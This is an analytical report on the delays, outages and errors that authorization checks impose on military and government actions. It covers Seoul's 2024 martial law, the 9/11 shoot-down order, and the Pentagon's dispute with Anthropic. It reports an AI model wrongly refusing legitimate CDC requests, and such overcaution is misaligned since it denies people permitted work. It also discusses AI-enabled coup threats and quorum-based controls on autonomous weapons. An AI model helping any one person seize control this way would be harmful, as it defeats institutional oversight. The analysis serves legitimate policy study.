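# The operational costs of authorization checks in time-critical military and government operations

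## What an authorization check is and what it can cost

An authorization check tests, before an action is taken, whether whoever ordered it has the legal power to order it by that procedure. Armies and governments run many such checks. A missile crew compares codes before turning its keys, a detective gets a warrant before searching a house, and a finance ministry requires a second signature on a large payment. Each check is meant to confirm institutional authorization, which is permission from an office or body acting under its own rules, rather than the wish of whichever individual controls the missiles, the police or the money.

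Until now people have done most of this checking. As AI systems take over work from soldiers and officials, some researchers propose that the AI do it instead and refuse orders that fail the check. The obvious objection is that a check takes time, can break down, and can give the wrong result, and in some military situations any of these could get people killed.

### One order, four questions

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and army helicopters carrying special forces set out for the National Assembly in Seoul. The helicopters needed clearance to enter the capital's airspace. To fully check the order behind that request, an officer would have needed to find out four things.

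Confirming who sent an order is called authentication, and it is the part of an authorization check that militaries have worked on hardest. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that launch procedures involve complex authentication measures to make sure an order comes from the national command authority and not from "some rogue element". Authentication was easy in Seoul because the helicopters were plainly the army's and the president had announced martial law himself.

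The next question is whether that office holds the power. In the South Korean case the answer was also yes, at least in general, because the constitution allows the president to declare martial law to meet a military threat or to keep public order, according to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*. The question is usually quick to answer for nuclear weapons too. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), found that practically every nuclear-armed state gives a single head of state the authority to order their use.

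An authorization check includes determining whether the power covers the specific action. The Seoul orders failed this test. A power to use troops to keep order is very different from a power to drag legislators out of their chamber, as some of the troops were instructed to do. Another order that night was to take computer servers from the National Election Commission. The head of the legal office at the Defense Counterintelligence Command, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, objected, as did all six of her colleagues there. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts her view that the seizure would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act, and that a search needs a clearly specified criminal allegation.

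One part of an authorization check is establishing whether the required procedure was followed. The cabinet has to review a declaration of martial law, but a president who holds the power and uses it for a permitted purpose can still skip that step. An officer at an air control desk can't see whether the review took place, so he would have to ask somebody and then decide whether to believe the answer.

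The questions get progressively harder. Software can answer the first almost at once by verifying a code, but the last two depend on law and on facts that are not in the message. The officers on duty that night had minutes to answer them. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon from office. A criminal court later sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and his appeal was still before the Seoul High Court in September 2026, as Financial News (2026) reported.

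### Who asks the questions now

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the officer at the desk, refused the helicopters three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won puts the delay at 40 minutes and argues that it gave lawmakers time to reach the building. The delay may have been shorter. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, used a transcript of the helicopters' radio traffic, in which the order to hold came at about 22:59 and the clearance at about 23:11, a wait of 12 minutes in the air. Won dates the first refusal to 22:46, before the helicopters were at the edge of the city, so clearance came 25 minutes after the first refusal. Either way, the troops came late, and at about 01:02 all 190 members present voted to lift martial law.

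Kim refused after asking one ordinary question and getting a bad answer, without using a four-question checklist. Others did less than that and still slowed the operation that night. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers on their way to seize the election servers stopped to eat instant noodles at a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. The Army's 1st Corps kept its troops in barracks after its legal director called the order unlawful, while other corps sent theirs. The national police chief sent officers to the National Assembly but did not cooperate with the order to arrest its members.

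American practice rests on the same kind of judgment, but lawyers are more involved. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told the Senate committee in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017) that troops must question, and ultimately refuse, orders that are illegal or do not come from appropriate authority. He added that legal advisers work with commanders at every step. But when a senator pressed him on how the military would establish that a nuclear order was illegal, he said the process was unclear, according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*.

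An AI system that replaces Colonel Kim will ask his question only if someone builds it to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) makes this point in studying how a small group might use AI to seize a state. When it was written, military AI simply followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for whether those instructions were lawful. If those operators are removed, the last three questions will go unasked unless designers build them into the system. The designers may have no duty to do so. In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Daniel Filan that under current law it might be legal to program military robots to obey only the US commander in chief.

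An AI may not be able to ask the questions well. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that without proper oversight such systems "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" of professional troops, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the questions also have no agreed answer. Filan remarked, half joking, that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, since the constitution provides for an army and a navy but not an air force. Davidson suggested that in such cases an AI might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, a court that wanted to seize power could command the AI systems to help it.

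### Approval by several people

The Forethought proposals start from the principle that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. There are two ways to arrange this.

One option is to keep the existing chain of command. Junior officers each command a small group of weapons, and a general who wants to use a large number has to go through them. This preserves something like the situation in Seoul, where an order had to pass through many people and any of them could balk. But it limits coordination, because a force split among fifty lieutenants cannot move as a single swarm.

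The other lets a large group of weapons act together, but its orders take effect only after several people have approved them. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The proposal leaves open whether every approver must agree or whether a quorum of any k of n named people would be enough. If everyone must agree, one unreachable official can stop the whole force, but if any two of nine are enough, a leader needs only two loyal approvers.

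Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest, more tentatively, a flat ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any domestic insurrection by humans. Although they don't dwell on this advantage, the ban would be much simpler to apply than a general instruction to obey the law, because it depends mostly on where the weapon is and whom it is aimed at. They concede that it could have dangerous edge cases.

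Davidson told Filan that the recommendations were "very high level", with the exact rules still to be written. Forethought also warns that overcautious rules could reduce productivity so much that institutions would be slow to adopt them and anyone seeking power would find them easier to remove. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that barely reduces productivity gives a leader no good excuse for scrapping it. The burden a check imposes therefore affects how much protection it gives, because a check that commanders hate may not be in place when it is needed.

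### Three costs

An authorization check can harm an operation through delay, unavailability, or error. Latency is the time the check adds between an order and the action. Availability is the share of time in which the check can be completed, and it falls when a server fails, an approver is asleep or dead, or an enemy jams the link. Errors are either false refusals, which block properly authorized orders, or false acceptances, which pass unauthorized ones.

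Emil Michael, the official responsible for the Pentagon's AI programmes, conflated two of these when he explained on a podcast why he had come to distrust Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that he recalled thinking, after the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation. Software going down is a loss of availability, while a guardrail stopping a lawful operation is a false refusal. They look the same to troops on the ground, but the remedies differ. Backup systems help when software goes down, but they don't help with a false refusal because a backup running the same rule will refuse the same order.

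False refusals also add up faster than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that a military AI handles 10,000 orders, one of them unauthorized, and that each of the four questions independently blocks 1% of proper orders by mistake. A proper order then has about a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of getting through. The check blocks roughly 390 proper orders to catch one unauthorized order, which it might still miss. Commanders would see those 390 refusals every week. That rate of false refusals would be intolerable for ordinary orders but might be acceptable for an order to fire on a parliament.

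A false acceptance lets through an unauthorized order that would also have gone through without the check. It therefore does new damage only if people trust the check enough to relax other safeguards, which could well happen if the AI's approval replaces a colonel's.

Designers also have to decide what a system does when the check cannot be completed. A system that fails closed refuses to act until someone can complete the check, while one that fails open acts anyway. For example, the electric lock on a fire exit should release when the power fails, but the one on a bank vault should stay locked. Failing closed means that an outage blocks every action that needs the check, but failing open gives attackers a reason to cause an outage, since they can then get past the check.

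### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced this choice for some seventy years. It is usually called the always/never dilemma, a name Feaver gave it. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, because an enemy who thinks a first strike could disable them has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authorization, because one detonation could start a war that ends civilizations.

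Feaver told the senators that measures for one side can weaken the other. Permissive action links, coded locks that disable a weapon without the right code, serve "never", but a unit that has lost contact with whoever holds the code can't use its weapon. Giving local commanders permission in advance serves "always", but makes it more likely that someone confused in the middle of a battle will use a weapon without good reason. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", meaning that it can't carry out even a valid order. He sees no single best balance and thinks it needs adjusting as technology and enemies change.

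He also describes a cost not listed above. When senior commanders impose controls so tight that their subordinates cannot do their jobs, the subordinates invent workarounds, which the seniors may not know about or fully understand. He calls this the paradox of control. Nobody repeals the rule, but it stops working, which is a less visible form of what Davidson and his colleagues fear.

The nuclear comparison is limited, however, because codes and locks guard against thieves, accidents and rogue officers but do little against the head of state, who in most nuclear countries is the one person entitled to give the order. The Forethought proposals are meant to guard against that person. Nuclear experience is therefore a good guide to how to keep a check fast and working under attack, but a much poorer guide to the third and fourth questions, which nuclear forces still leave largely to the judgment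 of officers and lawyers.

### Three cases

The harm a check can do depends on how much time is available and on what goes wrong if the answer is mistaken. Three cases, which recur in later sections, cover most of the range. The first comes from a Pentagon official's argument, and the other two are illustrations with assumed deadlines.

In an interview with Pirate Wires, Michael described a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound and a defensive weapon in orbit that has 90 seconds to see it, aim and fire. He argued that such a defence has to be automated, since nobody can station people in space to do it. The engagement happens at machine speed, meaning that it is over before a person can intervene. A false refusal could result in the destruction of a city. There is little legal doubt to resolve in those 90 seconds, because a government can decide years earlier that it may shoot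 down incoming warheads. The remaining question is mostly one of fact, whether the object is a warhead or a decoy.

In the second case, an intruder is copying files out of a government network at three in the morning, and the defenders have a few minutes to stop it. The official who runs the ministry's servers probably has the authority to disconnect them. Breaking into the foreign computer receiving the files probably needs a different office's permission. The intruder may also control the network over which the defenders would send a request for approval. An official who wanted to silence an election commission could order its servers offline and call it an emergency, and approving that order would be a false acceptance.

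The third is an order to send armed drones into a city in the country's own territory within hours. There may be a good reason for it, such as an armed attack that has overwhelmed the police. But hours are enough to reach a cabinet, a lawyer and perhaps a judge. Human troops can still go if the check wrongly blocks the order, while there may be no government left to correct the mistake if the check wrongly allows it. In Seoul, two hours and 35 minutes passed between the declaration of martial law and the vote to lift it, and lawmakers needed a good part of that time to get into the parliament building.

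## How long a check takes

How long an authorization check takes depends mostly on which steps it includes, because the steps differ enormously in speed. In Seoul, 25 minutes passed between Colonel Kim's first refusal and the helicopters' clearance, while he tried to find out what the flight was for. Software could have verified a digital signature on the request in less than a thousandth of a second.

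### The parts of the delay

Authentication is the quickest step. An order can carry a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. An ordinary processor verifies the signature in roughly a tenth of a millisecond.

The request then has to reach whatever system or person will check it, and the answer has to come back. Jones sent small messages between idle servers in a data centre for about 70 hours and, in *Network Latencies in the Data Center*, gives half a millisecond as a good estimate for the round trip. Over longer distances, the speed of light sets a minimum. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a request and answer over 1,000 kilometres of cable take at least 10 milliseconds. Through a satellite 550 kilometres up, the minimum is about 7 milliseconds, though real services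 usually take a few tens of milliseconds because ground stations and routers add delays. Through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, the minimum is nearly half a second.

The next step is to look up whether the sender's office holds the power. Google's paper *Zanzibar* (2019) describes a system that checks who may open files and videos in services such as Drive and YouTube. It held more than two trillion permission records and handled about 4.2 million checks a second at its busiest in one week of December 2018. Half of the routine checks took 3 milliseconds or less, and 99% took no more than about 15. Routine checks could use permission data more than ten seconds old. When a check needed fresher data, the servers often had to fetch it from another region, and the slowest 1% of these checks took over 76 milliseconds. An army would sometimes need the fresher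 data, for example if a minister lost office five seconds ago and the old records still show him in charge.

A lookup can only return what somebody has recorded. For example, it would show that the cabinet had reviewed a declaration of martial law only if an official had entered that fact, perhaps on the president's instructions.

An AI model could take on some of the legal questions that a database can't answer. The time it needs depends mainly on how much text it generates before reaching a conclusion. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take 20 seconds, and twice as much would take about twice as long.

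A person's quick judgment takes a similar time. In an experiment with AI advice on images, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) recorded an average response time of 14 seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published one officer's account of a commander who had 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike recommended by an AI. The legal officer had 30 of those seconds. The commander spent some of the time asking whether the strike fell under Australian rules or those of the allied force that had supplied the software, which is an authorization question. The account is not a measurement. The better-known claim that Israeli personnel approved each target from the Lavender system in about 20 seconds is disputed. Israel's military rejected the reporting behind it, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026)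 says the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong.

Official bodies are even slower. South Korea's National Assembly took two hours and 35 minutes to overturn martial law, which is very fast for a legislature, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove the president.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a digital signature | 0.1 milliseconds | typical figure |
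| Round trip within a data centre | 0.5 milliseconds | measured |
| Permission lookup | 3 milliseconds (76 or more for the slowest 1% needing fresh data) | measured |
| Round trip, 1,000 km of fibre | 10 milliseconds | calculated minimum |
| Round trip, low-orbit satellite | 7 milliseconds (tens in practice) | calculated minimum |
| Round trip, geostationary satellite | 480 milliseconds | calculated minimum |
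| Legal analysis by an AI model | 20 seconds | assumed |
| One person's quick judgment | 14 seconds | measured, image task |
| Emergency vote of a legislature | 2 hours 35 minutes | Seoul, 2024 |
| Ruling of a constitutional court | 4 months | Seoul, 2024–25 |

A check that involves a signature, a lookup and 1,000 kilometres of fibre takes about 13 milliseconds. A person who takes 14 seconds is about a thousand times slower, so faster computers would barely shorten a check that includes a human. The machine steps matter mainly when they repeat. If a swarm of 1,000 drones had to clear its orders one drone at a time, the checks would take 13 seconds, and it would be better to check the order once for the whole swarm.

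### Slack

The delay from a check is harmless only if it is shorter than the slack, which is the time available minus the time every other step needs.

In the missile defence case, the Pentagon's Emil Michael gave the weapon 90 seconds to see, aim and fire. If detecting and tracking the missile takes 50 seconds and aiming and firing takes another 25, that leaves 15 seconds for checks. A signature check and a slow lookup through a geostationary satellite take less than 0.6 seconds, so they fit easily, but the 20-second AI analysis does not. A person who averages 14 seconds would often answer too late because the average is so close to the limit, and that average comes from people who were already looking at the screen. The legal reasoning therefore has to happen beforehand, through pre-delegated authority, leaving only a quick test of whether the agreed conditions hold.

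AI can also increase slack by shortening the other steps. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the American targeting software Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If the target will stay put for an hour, that leaves a lawyer more time to review the strike. Commanders may prefer to use the saved time to strike more targets, which makes the lawyer the bottleneck. In that case the commanders have chosen the deadline, whereas an incoming missile would impose one.

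If the network intruder will finish copying in five minutes, and the defenders need one minute to confirm what they are seeing and another to disconnect the servers, they have three minutes to get permission. Whether that is enough depends heavily on how many people can give it.

### Waiting for approvers

Suppose the defenders contact n officials at once and need any k of them to approve. Assume the officials' response times are independent and exponentially distributed, each with mean m. Under this distribution, an official who hasn't answered is equally likely to answer in the next minute no matter how long the defenders have waited.

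With n officials who could answer, the first reply takes m/n on average. The wait then starts afresh with n−1 officials, so the second reply takes a further m/(n−1), and so on until k have replied. The expected total is

m × (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)).

If m is 5 minutes, two of two takes 5 × (1/2 + 1) = 7.5 minutes, while two of five takes 5 × (1/5 + 1/4) = 2.25 minutes. The last column below gives the chance that enough replies arrive within the three minutes of slack in the intruder case.

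| Approvals needed | Expected wait | Chance of finishing in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5 minutes | 45% |
| 2 of 2 | 7.5 minutes | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.9 minutes | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.25 minutes | 75% |
| 2 of 9 | 1.2 minutes | 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 11.4 minutes | 2% |

Requiring approval from any two of five people is faster on average than requiring it from a single approver, even though it takes twice as many approvals. Its expected wait of 2.25 minutes is well below the slack, but the permission would still come too late one time in four. A designer should therefore judge a check by how often it finishes in time rather than by its average wait.

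The delay also depends on whether both officials get the request at the same time. If the second official sees it only after the first has approved it, as in an ordinary chain of command, two approvals take 10 minutes on average and arrive within three minutes 12% of the time.

The formula underestimates delays in emergencies because it treats officials' response times as independent. At three in the morning most officials are asleep, and an attack that disables one official's phone may disable them all (a later section deals with keeping a quorum available). The model also assumes that everyone who answers approves the request. The fastest rule in the table, two of nine, also gives a leader the widest choice of loyal approvers.

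There is far more time for a check on the use of armed drones in a city. If the drones must arrive within six hours, and arming them and flying them there takes two, the remaining four hours would be enough for a cabinet meeting and advice from a lawyer, and probably for review by a judge on call. Korean legislators assembled and voted in less time than that, with troops on the way to stop them. Crews can also arm the drones while the cabinet meets, so the meeting would delay take-off only if it lasted longer than the arming.

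Even a check that fits within the available time can disrupt an operation if units apply it differently. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the AI recommends it, while the other waits for human review. The allies lose time, watch the same area twice and waste aircraft fuel. In her example, these problems come from the mismatch between the teams, which would disappear if both waited.

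### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

The best-documented case of a government trying to authorize force within minutes is the American response to the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Officers understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order an airliner shot down. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed what happened to that order as United Airlines Flight 93 flew towards Washington.

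Hijackers probably took over United Airlines Flight 93 at 9:28 on 11 September 2001. At 9:32 an air traffic controller in Cleveland heard a voice from the aircraft say that there was a bomb on board. By 9:34 the report had reached the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian agency that runs American air traffic. At about 9:36 the Cleveland centre asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to contact a nearby base. The FAA's command centre replied that people well above them had to make that decision. When the command centre raised the matter with headquarters again at 9:49, an official answered that everybody had just left the room. At 9:53 senior officials were still discussing whether to request fighters. The plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers had fought back. Nobody at FAA headquarters had asked the military for help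 with the flight.

The military's Northeast Air Defense Sector, which controlled the fighters over Washington, first heard of the hijacking of Flight 93 at 10:07, four minutes after the plane had crashed. Shortly after 10:10, an officer there, who didn't know the plane had been heading for the capital, told the fighter pilots they had no clearance to shoot.

Meanwhile, from 10:02, the Secret Service was reporting to the White House that an aircraft was approaching Washington, apparently based on a display of its projected path rather than its actual position. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide asked Vice President Dick Cheney for authority to engage the aircraft. Cheney gave the authorization, his chief of staff said, "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing". Cheney told the Commission that he was relying on an earlier call with President Bush. The Commission found no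 documentary evidence of that call, but the records are incomplete. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard about such a call and suggested that Cheney confirm the order with the president. Cheney called Bush at 10:18 and had his confirmation by about 10:20.

Bolten was suggesting an authorization check. The chain of command for the use of force normally runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the military commander, and doesn't include the vice president. The check took about two minutes and probably delayed nothing, because a White House officer had begun relaying the order to the Pentagon at 10:14.

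The order then moved slowly, reaching the air defence sector by instant message at 10:31. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers held it back because they were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it, so the pilots under their control never received it. At 10:39 Cheney wrongly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had their instructions. The only pilots with permission to fire belonged to another unit, which had launched at the Secret Service's request, outside the military chain of command.

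News of the Flight 93 hijacking took 33 minutes to get from FAA headquarters to the air defense sector that controlled the fighters. Cheney decided in seconds, and authorization took ten minutes at most, including the president's confirmation. Passing the order to the sector took another 16 to 21 minutes, and it never reached the pilots. The Commission estimated that Flight 93 would have arrived over Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, so the order reached the sector at least eight minutes too late. If the sector had been free to shoot without waiting for authorization, it would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find and intercept a plane whose position it did not know. It would have had at least 39 minutes if the FAA had called at 9:34.

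These figures do not fully separate information delays from authorization delays. Cleveland had the information at 9:36 and was ready to call a base, but it needed senior approval to ask for help. Part of the 33 minutes was therefore an authorization delay, though the approval was for requesting help rather than for shooting. An hour earlier, controllers in Boston had bypassed the same procedure by calling the air defence sector directly about the first hijacked plane. That call gave the military nine minutes' warning, the most it had for any of the four flights. The general in charge told the sector to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". Commanders can recall fighters after take-off, so there was little reason for either the call or the launch to wait for approval to shoot.

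Faster transmission would also have passed on mistakes sooner. At about 10:30 the White House heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to engage, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter.

### What hurry does to approval

If people account for most of the delay, one remedy is to have them decide faster, perhaps with an AI recommending the answer. Experiments suggest that this can weaken the check, although the effects vary and no participants judged whether an order was lawful.

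Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to move from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side. This rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 cases each). The countdown did seem to make these mistakes larger, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, though 19 cases each is too few to be confident. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. Their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring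 its advice) to 1 (adopting it entirely).

Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice from an AI under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Counting only trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. Every trial had a time limit, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time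 pressure. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the gap may reflect greater familiarity with AI.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence an approver requires. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people working without recommendations were cautious about saying yes. Recommendations made them less cautious but left their overall performance unchanged. An approver affected in the same way would wrongly refuse fewer valid orders but accept more invalid ones, and a test that measured only overall accuracy would not detect the change.

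Colonel Kim's most useful act was to refuse clearance when he didn't know what the flight was for. AI advice seems to make people less likely to respond that way. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw an AI's answer were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the AI was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to admit it and to override the AI, but they were still less willing to admit it than people without AI advice.

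Repetition may harm checks as much as hurry does. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a more worrying test, described by the software blog Hyrax, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and their success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for automatic approval at the time, so it had an interest in the result, but interviews are consistent with it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review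 when short of time. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless".

The same users were far more careful with plans than with individual requests. According to Hyrax, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and about 3% of its individual requests. An officer who approves one plan for a whole operation may therefore check it better than one who approves each of its 200 steps, and the 14-second delay occurs only once.

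## The argument from machine-speed warfare

Some officials argue that authorization checks will be too slow for armies to use once machines do most of the fighting. The strongest version of the argument has four steps.

1. Commanders have to make some decisions faster than anyone can complete a check.
2. Rival states will not slow down their own forces to keep such checks.
3. When two forces fight, the one that decides more slowly usually loses.
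4. A state that keeps its checks will therefore lose to one that drops them, and a conquered country has no constitutional order left to protect.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who gave the example of a missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, rejects the compromise of dropping the check only where there is no time for it. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he recounted his negotiations with Anthropic. He said the company offered an exception for the missile, then another when he described a drone swarm. He decided that exceptions were no use because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for.

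The argument from machine-speed warfare covers only missile defence and a few similar tasks, unless the need for very fast decisions there also justifies removing checks on slower ones. Those would include an order to send armed drones into a city, even when there are hours to review it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In emails described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he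 believed Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The two sides disagree about what Amodei said when Michael raised the missile example. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract Anthropic had proposed would have allowed missile defence. A defence official gave a slightly different account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, saying that the missile was intercontinental,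 the meeting was in January, and Amodei's answer amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out".

The accounts may be easier to reconcile than either side suggests. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. But on the podcast he said the company had offered him an exception for the missile. Perhaps Anthropic was willing to write missile defence into the contract and expected a call only about uses nobody had foreseen. Its denial would then be true, and Michael would still have a fair complaint, because no commander should have to phone a supplier during an operation.

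In practice, Anthropic could not hold up an operation. Nobody disputed in the district court that the two bans existed only in the contract, that the company could not see the military's prompts, and that it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. Anthropic did control how each model was trained, and a model can refuse proper requests because of its training or safeguards. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude wrongly refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for reasons unrelated to the two bans. The agency was using the version sold to the general public, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

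On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. The company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation under the older law, which she read as covering covert sabotage rather than open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold an exclusion under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*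 (2026), the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

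Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that the company shapes each version's behaviour in training. This argument applies to any military AI, because every supplier has some influence over which orders its future models will obey. Judge Lin noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which limits the danger, but testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

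### A company's veto and a state's check

Most of the Pentagon's complaints are about who would hold the veto. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" determining the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026) wrote in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". These are good objections to a company's veto. Voters can't remove the company's executives, and an enemy could stop an operation by cutting the company's phone line.

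The objection about unelected executives does not apply to a check that the state's own institutions write and run. A cabinet, a court or a legal officer would decide what is permitted, and the company's software would at most confirm that they had made that decision. Such a check could still be slow or break down, but those are engineering problems. Amodei accepted the principle when he said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

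The wording the Pentagon wanted also leaves room for a check. A contract for "all lawful uses" permits only lawful ones, so somebody has to decide which uses are lawful. The Pentagon says it makes that decision itself, and one of its officials told Albergotti that it "has only given out lawful orders". People who propose authorization checks worry that it may someday give unlawful ones.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a directive on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers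 of up to a year. Trump also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The clause mainly protects availability. It rules out a company's kill switch. It would probably also rule out a check that ran on the company's servers or needed its staff's approval, because the company could block a weapon by not answering. The clause doesn't rule out a check run by the government, since it restricts only companies and adversaries. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law and defines the chain of command as one that exercises authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

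The clause is harder to apply to a model whose maker has trained it to refuse unauthorized orders. If the government asked for the refusals and tested them, the company would not be preventing anything. If the company added them on its own, officials could call them a capability to prevent use, even if the company had announced them. A supplier that wants its models to make authorization checks therefore needs a government customer that wants them too. The government's approval will usually come from the executive branch, so the officials the checks are meant to restrain could order their removal.

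In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, two former officials give separate views of the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the clause settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the administration admits. He warns that holding commanders accountable works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks.

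### How short the deadlines are

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, which leaves time to phone a president. But a defender who wants to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release decoys, has only roughly three to five minutes. Satellites need part of that time to detect the launch and work out the missile's path, and the interceptor needs more to reach it. Michael's figure of 90 seconds is plausible for this kind of defence, although he was describing a hypersonic missile.

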